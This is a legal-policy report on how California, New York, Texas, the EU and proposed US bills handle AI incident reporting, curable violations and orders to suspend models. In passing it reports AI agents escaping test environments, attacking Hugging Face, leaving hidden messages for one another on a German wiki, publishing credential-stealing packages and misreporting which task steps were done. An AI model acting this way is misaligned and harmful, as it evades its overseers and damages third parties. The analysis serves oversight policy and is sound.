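After the initial report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has acted to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The words "if possible" keep an irremediable breach from staying open forever, but they also allow a developer to stop sending updates about stolen weights while copies are still circulating.

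Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. Herbosch argues that judges should still accept the Commission's reading, because the reporting duty exists to keep the AI Office informed of systemic risks and EU courts interpret provisions in light of their purpose. This is a good argument for reading an unclear word broadly, but it is a weaker basis for a fine, since a company could reply that the enforcer had added to the legislature's list.

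The Act may not cover an unreleased model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official says the Act can still apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

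In the Hugging Face case, some of OpenAI's agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released on July 9, during the incident. Herbosch thinks that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the unreleased model's part in it. An incident involving only unreleased models might fall outside the duty. This is a serious gap for theft, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

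### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission, though SB 53 did not require it to report the attack in its home state. The Commission confirmed on July 23 that it had received a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

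In a second, less clear case, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers to leave results and hints for one another between May 11 and July 2. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the episode fits neither category cleanly.

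When journalists asked about the wiki on September 7, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required one. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and a little-used wiki full of agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI could report anyway with little risk because the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company had also just promised to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

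This report may not have been about the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* also connects Regnier's answer to the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, says OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier's quoted words do not name the incident, so he may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face.

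Euractiv reported that OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages in May, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to Herbosch. OpenAI says it could not confirm that its agents tried to exploit security flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report under the Act, and the AI Office learned of the incident after independent researchers exposed it or after contact with the company.

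If OpenAI did report the wiki, the legal definition does not easily explain its choices, because an attempt to steal credentials is much closer to a cybersecurity breach than unwanted posts are. OpenAI may have lacked the facts about RubyGems, or it may have reported what was already attracting attention. Either way, the AI Office cannot assume that nothing has happened when a developer reports nothing.

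### One theft under three laws

Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday that an outsider has copied the weights of its best publicly available model. No one has been hurt yet. The table assumes that New York's law is in force and that the developer has signed the EU's Code.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | AI Act and Code, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty: August 2025; enforcement powers: August 2026 |
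| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, three requiring harm | The same four kinds | The Act's four outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code |
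| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | The Code requires no publication of incident reports |
| Weights stolen, no one hurt | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |

The AI Office should learn of the theft by Saturday, but California and New York may never learn of it. If someone used the stolen copy to injure a person two years later, the developer would have to report to the states only once it discovered the connection. Their reporting duty therefore depends on a fact that the developer is badly placed to learn. An early report could let the government look for the copies and warn other developers with the same security weakness, though it would not bring the weights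 back. However, LawAI notes that SB 53 does not authorize the state to share reports with other developers.

The EU's result is less certain than the table suggests, because a developer that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft without physical damage is not a serious incident under the Act's own definition.

None of the three reporting duties requires the developer to tell the victim. Under the Code, a report on the Medicare breach would have gone to Brussels, not to Australia. All three deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so none would have helped before OpenAI noticed the breach.

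### Other ways to find out

Victims sometimes find a breach first, as Hugging Face did. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The emergency office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. A victim also may not know whose model attacked it. When someone steals a developer's weights, the developer is the direct victim, so there may be nobody outside the company to report the theft.

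Independent researchers exposed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents because the agents left traces on public websites. Such researchers have little chance of finding a theft from a private network or a test result that a company left out of a report.

Regulators can also learn of failures from employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee", one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. If a fired employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share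 the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter.

The law protects disclosures about violations of SB 53 and about specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. California's narrow reporting trigger therefore weakens whistleblowing as well. If a company had no duty to report a theft of model weights, an employee who reveals that the company hid it is not disclosing a violation. The employee would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the theft created a catastrophic danger, which might be easy for a model that can help design biological weapons and hard for most others. A hidden test failure is a simpler case, because a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation.

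An engineer outside the safety and security teams may not be a covered employee under SB 53, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits journalists. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* includes not retaliating against people who inform the authorities, but only in a list of practices joined by "and/or". This is much weaker protection than a right to sue.

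Audits can find failures that nobody inside the company has noticed or wants to mention. California has passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Recommendations the state published on November 18 would go further and make independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and use. Now, large developers send the emergency office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. LawAI observes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

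A subpoena or formal request for information can force a company to produce what it would not volunteer, but an authority has to know enough to ask. The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers. It later demanded more detail from OpenAI and Anthropic because the Commission found their voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack. Neither authority would have had a reason to ask about a theft that only the developer knew of.

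### The case for narrow triggers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. KQED reports that legislators softened its successor, SB 53, to overcome industry pushback. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control.

A high reporting threshold is defensible for several reasons. Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and a model that probes the limits of its test environment may be doing what the testers asked. If every such event required a report, a small office would spend its time on trivial ones and could miss a serious one. Test reports may also describe unfixed security flaws or methods for getting dangerous help from a model, so a government database of them would be an attractive target for hackers. Developers might also test less if they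 had to report everything they found.

The concern about the volume of reports is weaker if only events outside the test trigger reporting. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. A rule covering unauthorized access to outside systems would have produced three reports, rather than the thousands that could have resulted from a rule covering every unusual result. A state office could manage even the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California, though that is a large number for a company.

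LawAI proposes that developers report any theft of unreleased weights, any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any circumvention of their controls, whether or not harm followed. Developers can observe most of these events, so they would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report. "Circumvention" would still need a careful definition, or developers could end up reporting routine tests. The proposal would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which answers the worry that they would stop looking for them.

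Laws should require reports even when they contain sensitive information, and keep those reports confidential. California and New York already exempt them from public-records requests, and a first report of stolen weights does not need to explain how to repeat the theft. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the regulator acted on what it learned.

Near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not, are harder to handle. LawAI would have developers report them too, which could overload the emergency office. Under the Code, developers track near misses and can report them as combined figures when a pattern seems connected to a serious incident. This takes less work, but a regulator would learn of the pattern only after a serious incident that earlier reports might have helped prevent.

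Newsom's September order asked state agencies to recommend a definition that includes loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and the November recommendations call for expanded incident reporting. The legislature has not yet changed SB 53, so a developer that discovered today that its weights had been stolen could still legally choose not to tell the state.

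## Deciding whether a breach can be cured

An authority that learns of a breach may have to give the company a chance to fix it before going to court. Texas gives AI companies 60 days. Its law also bases the penalty on whether a fix is possible, with a minimum of $80,000 for a violation that a court finds "uncurable" and a maximum of $12,000 for a curable one. The legislature did not explain how to tell the two kinds of violation apart.

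### How the Texas Act works

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its prohibitions for private companies, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, mostly depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. The Act does not require developers to protect model weights or report incidents, so it would not cover a theft of weights or a misleading safety report. It is still worth studying because it makes courts separate curable violations from uncurable ones, and *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) suggests that other states may copy it.

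Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. The attorney general can demand documents from a company after a consumer complains through a state website. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) notes that the Act gives no power to investigate without a complaint, although the attorney general can sue over violations found through investigations under other state laws.

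An attorney general who concludes that a company has violated the Act must send it a written notice and then wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue at all if, within that time, the company cures the violation and sends a written statement that it has

- cured the violation
- provided documents showing how
- made any changes to its internal policies needed to prevent further violations.

The 60-day wait applies even when nobody could cure the violation, and the Act makes no exception for emergencies. The wait also covers every kind of lawsuit, so the attorney general cannot use the Act to get an injunction during those 60 days.

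A company that does not cure the violation owes a civil penalty.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation |
| Breach of a written statement of cure | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| Continued | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

Daily penalties can affect the total penalty more than whether the violation is curable. A curable violation that continues for 60 days could cost between $120,000 and $2.4 million, while a single uncurable one costs at most $200,000. The Act does not specify whether days within the cure period count toward the daily penalties.

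The method of counting violations matters even more. According to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Giovanni Capriglione, the legislator who wrote the bill, said that it allows a penalty for each violation, much as an Illinois privacy law once did for each scan of a person's face or fingerprint. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to encourage self-harm, and the chatbot does so in 1,000 conversations. The company would owe at least $80 million if each conversation counted as an uncurable violation, but could owe as little as $80,000 if the whole deployment counted as one.

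The attorney general must first judge whether the company's fix is good enough. The court decides whether the violation was curable only if the case reaches it. If the attorney general accepts the fix, no judge will review it, so a lenient attorney general could accept weak fixes for years without any court ruling on what counts as a cure.

Two other provisions can protect a company even when the harm is permanent. The attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over an AI system that has not been deployed, so a model that escaped during internal testing could do permanent damage without any penalty under the Act, though the provision does not rule out an injunction. A company also has a defense if it discovered the violation through its own testing or feedback from others. Latham & Watkins' *Texas Signs Responsible AI Governance Act Into Law* (2025) describes the Act as limiting liability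 for companies that identify and cure their own violations, but the defense as written does not require a cure. Read literally, it would protect a company whose testers found a violation it could not cure after people had been hurt.

Neither the code nor the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the bill that created the Act, defines "curable" or "uncurable", and no court appears to have interpreted the words. The attorney general sued nobody under the Act in its first six months, according to Driscoll. On October 23, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's safety, but Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* reports claims only under the state's consumer protection law and a law on children's online safety.

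Paxton had good reasons to prefer the consumer protection law, which is in another part of the *Business and Commerce Code*. Under that law, the state has to contact a company only seven days before suing, and the company cannot end the case by stopping the conduct after that contact. The state can skip the contact if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. Driscoll adds that a case is easier to prove under the consumer protection law than under the AI Act, which requires intent. The consumer protection law's penalties of up to $10,000 per violation are much lower than the AI Act's penalties for an uncurable violation, but the state does not have to give the company 60 days to avoid them.

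### Stopping a violation or undoing it

Curing a violation might only require a company to end it and comply from then on, or it might also require the company to undo the effects.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered what it means to remedy a breach in *Schuler v Wickman* (1973). Schuler, a German manufacturer, had hired Wickman to sell its presses in Britain. Wickman promised to visit six car manufacturers every week but missed some of the visits. Schuler could end the contract if Wickman committed a material breach and did not remedy it within 60 days of a written request. Wickman could not go back and make a missed visit, so if "remedy" meant undoing the past, it could never have saved the contract. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought the more natural meaning was putting matters right for the future. He compared this to curing a disease, which does not remove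 the effects the disease has already had.

That comparison also shows the problem with the forward-looking meaning. A doctor can cure an infection after the patient has lost a leg, but most people would not then say that everything was all right.

The wording of the Texas Act gives some support to the view that a cure requires more than stopping the violation. Its notice procedure covers a company that "has violated or is violating" the Act, and a company whose violation is already over has nothing left to stop. The written statement also lists preventing further violations separately from curing the original one, which suggests that a cure must address what already happened. A company could reply that "cure" refers to ending the current violation and the policy changes refer to preventing new ones.

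Neither meaning of "cure" works when taken to the extreme. Almost every violation would be curable if stopping were always enough, which would leave little use for the highest penalty range, and almost none would be if a company had to undo every effect. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless, so a Texas court would probably look for a meaning between the two. English courts have done this for about ninety years, mostly in lease disputes.

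### What English courts ask

Section 146 of the Law of Property Act 1925 protects tenants in England and Wales by requiring a landlord to send the tenant a notice before ending a lease over most breaches. If the breach is "capable of remedy", the notice must require the tenant to remedy it. If the landlord wrongly treats a breach as irremediable, the notice is invalid, so tenants often have a reason to ask a court what "capable of remedy" means.

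In *Rugby School v Tannahill*, the lease banned immoral use of the premises, and the tenant used them for prostitution. The trial judge, MacKinnon, reasoned that a tenant who breaks a promise to do something can still do it, but one who breaks a promise not to do something can only stop, "perhaps accompanied with apology", which does not remedy the breach. In 1935 the Court of Appeal agreed that this breach was irremediable, but did not fully accept MacKinnon's general rule. It relied on the bad reputation that the premises would keep after the prostitution stopped, which would reduce the property's value.

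MacKinnon's rule would fit Texas's AI Act poorly. The Act consists mostly of prohibitions, so the rule would make nearly every violation impossible to cure, including one that a company ended before it affected anyone.

Later judges concentrated on the harm to the landlord. In *Expert Clothing Service & Sales Ltd v Hillgate House Ltd* (1985), a tenant had missed a deadline for rebuilding the premises and had failed to tell the landlord about a mortgage. The Court of Appeal held that both breaches were remediable. isurv's *Expert Clothing v Hillgate House* summarizes the test as whether the tenant could effectively remedy the harm by complying within a reasonable time of the notice and paying money. The landlord would still get the same building and the same information, but later than agreed.

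The court extended this approach to prohibitions in *Savva and Another v Houssein* in 1996. A tenant had changed a sign and altered the premises without the landlord's consent. The tenant could no longer get consent in advance, but could take down the sign and restore the premises. Lord Justice Staughton held that this would cure the breach because it would remove the "mischief", meaning the harm the breach had caused.

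Subletting without permission is an awkward exception. In 1974, the court held in *Scala House and District Property Co Ltd v Forbes* that a tenant could not remedy it. Three decades later, in *Akici v LR Butlin Ltd*, a tenant had shared possession of the premises with a company, and the court considered the breach remedied because the sharing had stopped. Estates Gazette explains that Lord Justice Neuberger thought most breaches by tenants should in principle be remediable, since the landlord is also entitled to compensation, but the 1974 decision still bound him on subletting. Subletting and sharing possession can cause a landlord much the same trouble, so it is hard to see why only sharing is remediable. Texas courts could avoid such results by asking about harm in each case instead of declaring whole types of violation uncurable.

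The Court of Appeal confirmed the practical approach in 2025 in *Kulkarni v Gwent Holdings*, a dispute over a shareholders' agreement. Gowling WLG's *Can a repudiatory breach be remedied* gives the example of a tenant who repaints a house in the sixth year of a lease instead of the fifth, which breaks the promise but still leaves the landlord with a painted house. According to 11KBW's *Remediability of breach of contract*, lasting prejudice to the other side can matter, but the violator's motive usually does not. This makes sense for AI too, because copies of model weights are equally hard to recover whether an engineer sold them or left them on an unprotected server. A court can consider motive when it chooses an amount within the penalty range.

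The English decisions do not bind a Texas court, and they are lenient for reasons that do not apply in Texas. A tenant whose breach is irremediable may lose a home or business, while an AI company would pay a larger fine. English landlords also receive compensation as part of the remedy. The Texas Act does not require a company to compensate anyone to cure a violation, and it gives victims no right to sue under it. If a Texas court accepted a late fix as readily as English courts do, the victim would be worse off than an English landlord.

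An English judge who finds a breach irremediable can still let the tenant keep the lease, but a Texas judge who finds a violation uncurable must impose a penalty of at least $80,000, even if the lasting harm is slight. That could make Texas judges reluctant to call a violation uncurable.

### When better security comes too late

Stolen personal data resembles stolen model weights more closely than an unpainted house does. California's consumer privacy law lets people sue for fixed damages, originally $100 to $750 per person per incident, if a company's inadequate security allows someone to steal certain personal data. Under section 1798.150(b), they must first give the company 30 days' notice. If a cure is possible and the company cures the violation in that time, they cannot claim the fixed damages, though they can still sue for their actual financial losses.

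In 2020, California voters approved an amendment establishing that a company does not cure a data breach just by introducing reasonable security afterward. Without this rule, a company could have argued that it had cured its failure to keep data secure by starting to do so, even though the thief would still have the data. The amended section does not specify what would count as a cure, and in many cases there may be none.

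Texas also considers the people affected in its privacy law, which it passed two years before the AI Act. According to FindLaw's *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure*, to use that law's 30-day cure period, a company must state that it told the consumer it had addressed the privacy violation, if it has the consumer's contact details. The AI Act has no such requirement. Telling victims does not undo the harm, but it can help them protect themselves or seek compensation under another law.

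### Can unlearning cure unlawful training?

A developer that trained a model on material it had no right to use may offer a technical fix. Machine unlearning changes the model to remove the material's influence, and filters block outputs that resemble the material. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither can cure the original violation.

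Utsunomiya and colleagues assume a perfect fix, after which the model gives exactly the same outputs as one retrained without the disputed data. They still conclude that the developer is liable because, in their view, it infringed copyright when it downloaded the works and again when it trained on them, and nothing the model does later can change that. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen property and may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft.

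They also argue that the weights might legally be a copy of the works if someone could extract the works from them, even when a filter stops ordinary users from doing so. And they argue that after deleting the data, the developer keeps the head start it gained by avoiding the cost of licenses and releasing its model earlier. If the only risk were having to delete the data when caught, a developer might decide that breaking the law was worthwhile.

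The argument relies on training being unlawful, which courts have not settled. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* against the company's use of pirated books. But the same judge held that training on books was fair use, which copyright law allows. The argument is therefore stronger for unlawful downloading than for training.

The paper names Marino and colleagues (2025) as taking the opposing view because they present unlearning as a possible tool for complying with regulation. Defenders of that view can best reply by accepting that the unlawful copying happened and pointing out that laws with cure periods excuse some completed violations. Every violation is in the past by the time someone cures it, and a late report is a completed violation as soon as the deadline passes. Even the thief's lighter punishment is a reason to consider a later fix when setting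 the sanction.

The assumption of a perfect fix also weakens the paper's point about the head start. If the changed model behaves exactly like one trained without the data, it has lost the abilities it gained from the data. The developer keeps whatever money and customers it gained before the fix, but a court can estimate their value and order the developer to pay. The argument about copies holds up better, because two models with different weights can give identical outputs, and someone with the weights might still be able to recover the works. In practice, unlearning may be far from perfect, which would strengthen both points.

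Utsunomiya and colleagues are right that unlearning does not erase liability for infringement. US copyright law has no general cure period that would let a developer escape a claim by fixing its model. But their conclusion does not apply to every law. If a privacy law requires a company to delete someone's data on request and the company misses the deadline, successful unlearning could still meet the requirement, though late.

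### A test for five breaches

The lease cases, the privacy rule and the debate about training suggest a test of four questions, asked in order. No court or legislature has adopted it.

1. What harm was the duty meant to prevent?
2. Can the violator still do what the duty required, or stop what it prohibited? If not, the breach is uncurable.
3. After the violator does so, is anyone still substantially worse off in the way the duty was meant to prevent? If not, the breach is curable.
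4. Can the violator make up for that loss within the cure period, with money or in some other way? If so, the breach is curable, but the violator has not cured it until it has done this. If not, the breach is uncurable.

A court that thinks stopping the breach is enough would not go past question 2. The table applies both meanings of "cure" to five breaches, assuming that a law with a cure period covers them all. The Texas Act does not cover them all, and California's SB 53, which covers several, has no cure period. The same questions could still help a court decide how severe a violation of SB 53 was.

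| Breach | If stopping is enough | If the violator must undo the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished safety framework | Curable | Usually curable |
| Late report | Curable | Depends on what happened during the delay |
| False report | Curable | Uncurable if someone relied on it and cannot reverse the decision |
| Leaked weights | Curable | Uncurable |
| Unlawfully used training data | Curable if the developer stops using it | Often curable with payment |

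A developer must publish its safety framework so that the public and the state can check its promises. If it publishes a month late, people can start checking then, and probably nobody has lost much. But late publication might not cure the breach if the developer released a dangerous model during that month and outsiders would have spotted a gap in its plans.

The tenant in *Expert Clothing* could remedy a late notice about a mortgage because the landlord could still use the information. A late incident report can likewise be remedied if the regulator can still do everything it would have done earlier. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 30 days before it told Australia. If nobody else used the same weakness in that time, the late report would still have served most of its purpose. If criminals had used it to steal patient records, no report could have restored the chance to stop them.

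Often nobody will know what a regulator would have done if the developer had reported earlier. It seems fairer to make the developer prove that the delay did no harm, since the developer caused the uncertainty.

A company can always comply late by replacing a false report with a true one. But a false report can do more damage than a missing one, because a regulator who has received nothing may ask questions. A company that hid a failed safeguard from its regulator could cure the breach by correcting the report before releasing the model, but not by correcting it a year later if people had already copied the model or used it to cause harm. If a late correction were always enough, the company could benefit from the lie until it received a notice, file a true report just before the cure period ended, and pay no penalty.

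A developer whose model weights leaked because it broke its security promises can fix its security and keep those promises from then on, but California's privacy rule shows why that does not cure the breach. The duty was meant to keep the weights away from outsiders, and the developer cannot recall the copies they hold. A daily penalty would probably stop applying once the developer fixed its security, because the copies are a lasting effect of the violation, not a continuing violation.

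Unlawful use of training data can be more curable than a leak, although *No Retroactive Cure* argues otherwise. When a developer uses an author's book without a license, much of the author's loss is financial, and the developer can pay for it. The developer would also have to stop using the unlawful copies and deal with any that remain in the model. A court might order it to delete the model because of those remaining copies. Payment works less well for medical records or intimate photographs, because the people concerned might not have agreed to their use at any price.

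The same questions apply to conduct that the Texas Act does prohibit. A company that designed a chatbot to encourage suicide could cure the violation by withdrawing the chatbot before anyone used it, but not if someone had died after following its advice. A court that required a company only to stop the conduct to cure a violation would treat the two cases alike.

### Are cure periods worth having?

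A cure period works well for small faults that are easy to correct. The Texas Act requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. If an agency forgets, a letter can get the notice added within days, while a lawsuit could take a year to do the same. An article from the dispute-resolution company JAMS describes the Texas cure period as a way to encourage voluntary compliance with less costly enforcement, and proposes adding mediation. A warning is also fairer when a law is new and uses words that nobody has interpreted. The attorney general also gets a written promise and documents about how the company made the fix.

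The disadvantage of a cure period is that a company can wait for a notice of violation before complying. If it can then fully cure the violation, its expected penalty for waiting is zero, whether its chance of being caught is 5 percent or 95 percent. That may be acceptable when the violation is failing to provide a required notice, since the public loses little. It is much worse when the effects are permanent, if courts accept stopping the violation as a cure. The company can then commit one violation without penalty, while the victims are left with the harm. It might be able to do this more than once, because the Act does not limit how many times a company can use the cure period.

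Texas reduces this problem by setting higher penalties for uncurable violations, which a company cannot avoid with a quick fix. But this works only if courts are willing to find that some violations cannot be cured. Either way, the 60-day wait delays an injunction when a dangerous system is still running, and it serves no purpose when the harm is complete and nothing can be fixed.

A legislature could keep the benefits of a cure period and remove most of the problem by letting the authority sue at once when harm is permanent or urgent. The Texas consumer protection law already has a similar exception to its seven-day contact rule. With such an exception, the authority would have to judge whether harm was permanent before it had all the facts, and a company could challenge that judgment in court. The legislature could also require companies to notify and compensate victims as part of a cure,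 or give each company only one chance to cure. Colorado's general privacy law gave companies 60 days to cure violations, but only until January 1, 2025. This gave them time to learn the new rules without permanently exempting first violations.

Texas's AI cure period has no end date. Driscoll notes that the state legislature does not meet again until 2027, so for now only a court can decide what "uncurable" means.

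## Orders to stop, withdraw or delete a model

Even when a company can no longer cure a breach, an authority may be able to prevent the next one. The mildest orders require an added safeguard and let the company keep operating. Stricter orders appoint an outside monitor, suspend work on a model or take it off the market, and the strictest require the model to be destroyed. The EU's AI Office has held several of these powers over frontier models since August 2, 2026, but by early December it had publicly used only the power to demand information. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a bill that Congress has not passed.

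### Safeguards and outside monitors

An order to add safeguards works best when everyone knows what went wrong. California is seeking such an order against OpenAI, an injunction that would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge can easily confirm that these systems exist, but it is harder to know whether they will work, as the alleged September escape from OpenAI's repaired test environment suggests. A court could instead order a result, such as keeping agents off the open internet, and let the company choose the method. The company could not satisfy that order with paperwork, but it might not know how to comply.

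An outside monitor can check whether the safeguards work. When the FTC settled with Rite Aid in 2023 over its use of facial recognition, the order required independent assessments of the chain's data security and a yearly certification from its chief executive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would let a Commerce Department official order an AI developer to obtain an outside assessment of its safety measures after a critical safety incident. This power would apply only to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

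The developer would hire a government-licensed organization as its assessor. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill would also shield assessors from nearly every lawsuit over a catastrophe, except where their own willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is sensible, because few firms would take the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But under the bill, an assessor's main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing its license, and developers may prefer to hire lenient assessors. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules.

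### Suspending work on a model

A regulator that issues permits can stop a company quickly by suspending its permit, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a permit to train a frontier model, so an authority that wants to stop training needs another legal basis.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that it had knowingly released unsafe products to the public. Mother Jones reported that in the fall he sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. A temporary injunction binds a company while the case continues. To get one in Florida, a party normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm and that the order serves the public interest.

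The permanence of some AI harms helps the state show irreparable harm, but its request is weaker in other ways. The June lawsuit concerned products that people were already using, while the request would restrict the development of new ones, so the state would need to connect the two. A court can also punish disobedience only if its order is clear, and "safety standards" has no clear meaning until someone chooses the third party and the standards.

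OpenAI did some of what Florida wanted without an order. It called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had done. It also said it would continue training only after improving its safeguards. Voluntary stops like these can happen within a day, but the company decides when they end. According to California, OpenAI's September pause lasted five days.

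The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are the same as those in California's SB 53. The Secretary would start with a provisional order and could follow it with a final one.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
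|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding with facts and reasons |
| Developer's chance to respond | Notice and a chance to cure first, unless the danger is too close | Expedited hearing, if the developer asked for one |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Court review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order | Federal court in Washington, D.C. |

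At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires.

The chance to cure makes more sense with an emergency order than in Texas. A company that let an agent escape cannot undo the escape, but it can seal the test environment, and the order covers only what might happen next. An order could also be narrow, for example by letting a developer keep running a model as long as certain security measures are in place.

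Orders would automatically cover modified versions of the model, and new models trained substantially on its outputs after the order arrives. Without this rule, a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under another name. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not a thief who had taken the weights and was acting alone.

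Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or willfully directed someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both. The prison term may deter an executive more than a penalty the company would pay. The Attorney General could also get a court order enforcing compliance without proving irreparable harm, which Florida cannot do.

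The threshold is high enough that the power might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The attack did little damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents, or the next ones, could soon do something far worse. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the executive branch could restrict a model for that reason.

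A separate House bill would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. It would also require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off users' access and shut the model down completely. The FRONTIER Act would benefit from the same requirement, because the threat of prison does not help engineers comply if they have no reliable way to find and stop every running copy.

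Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package of AI bills might be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

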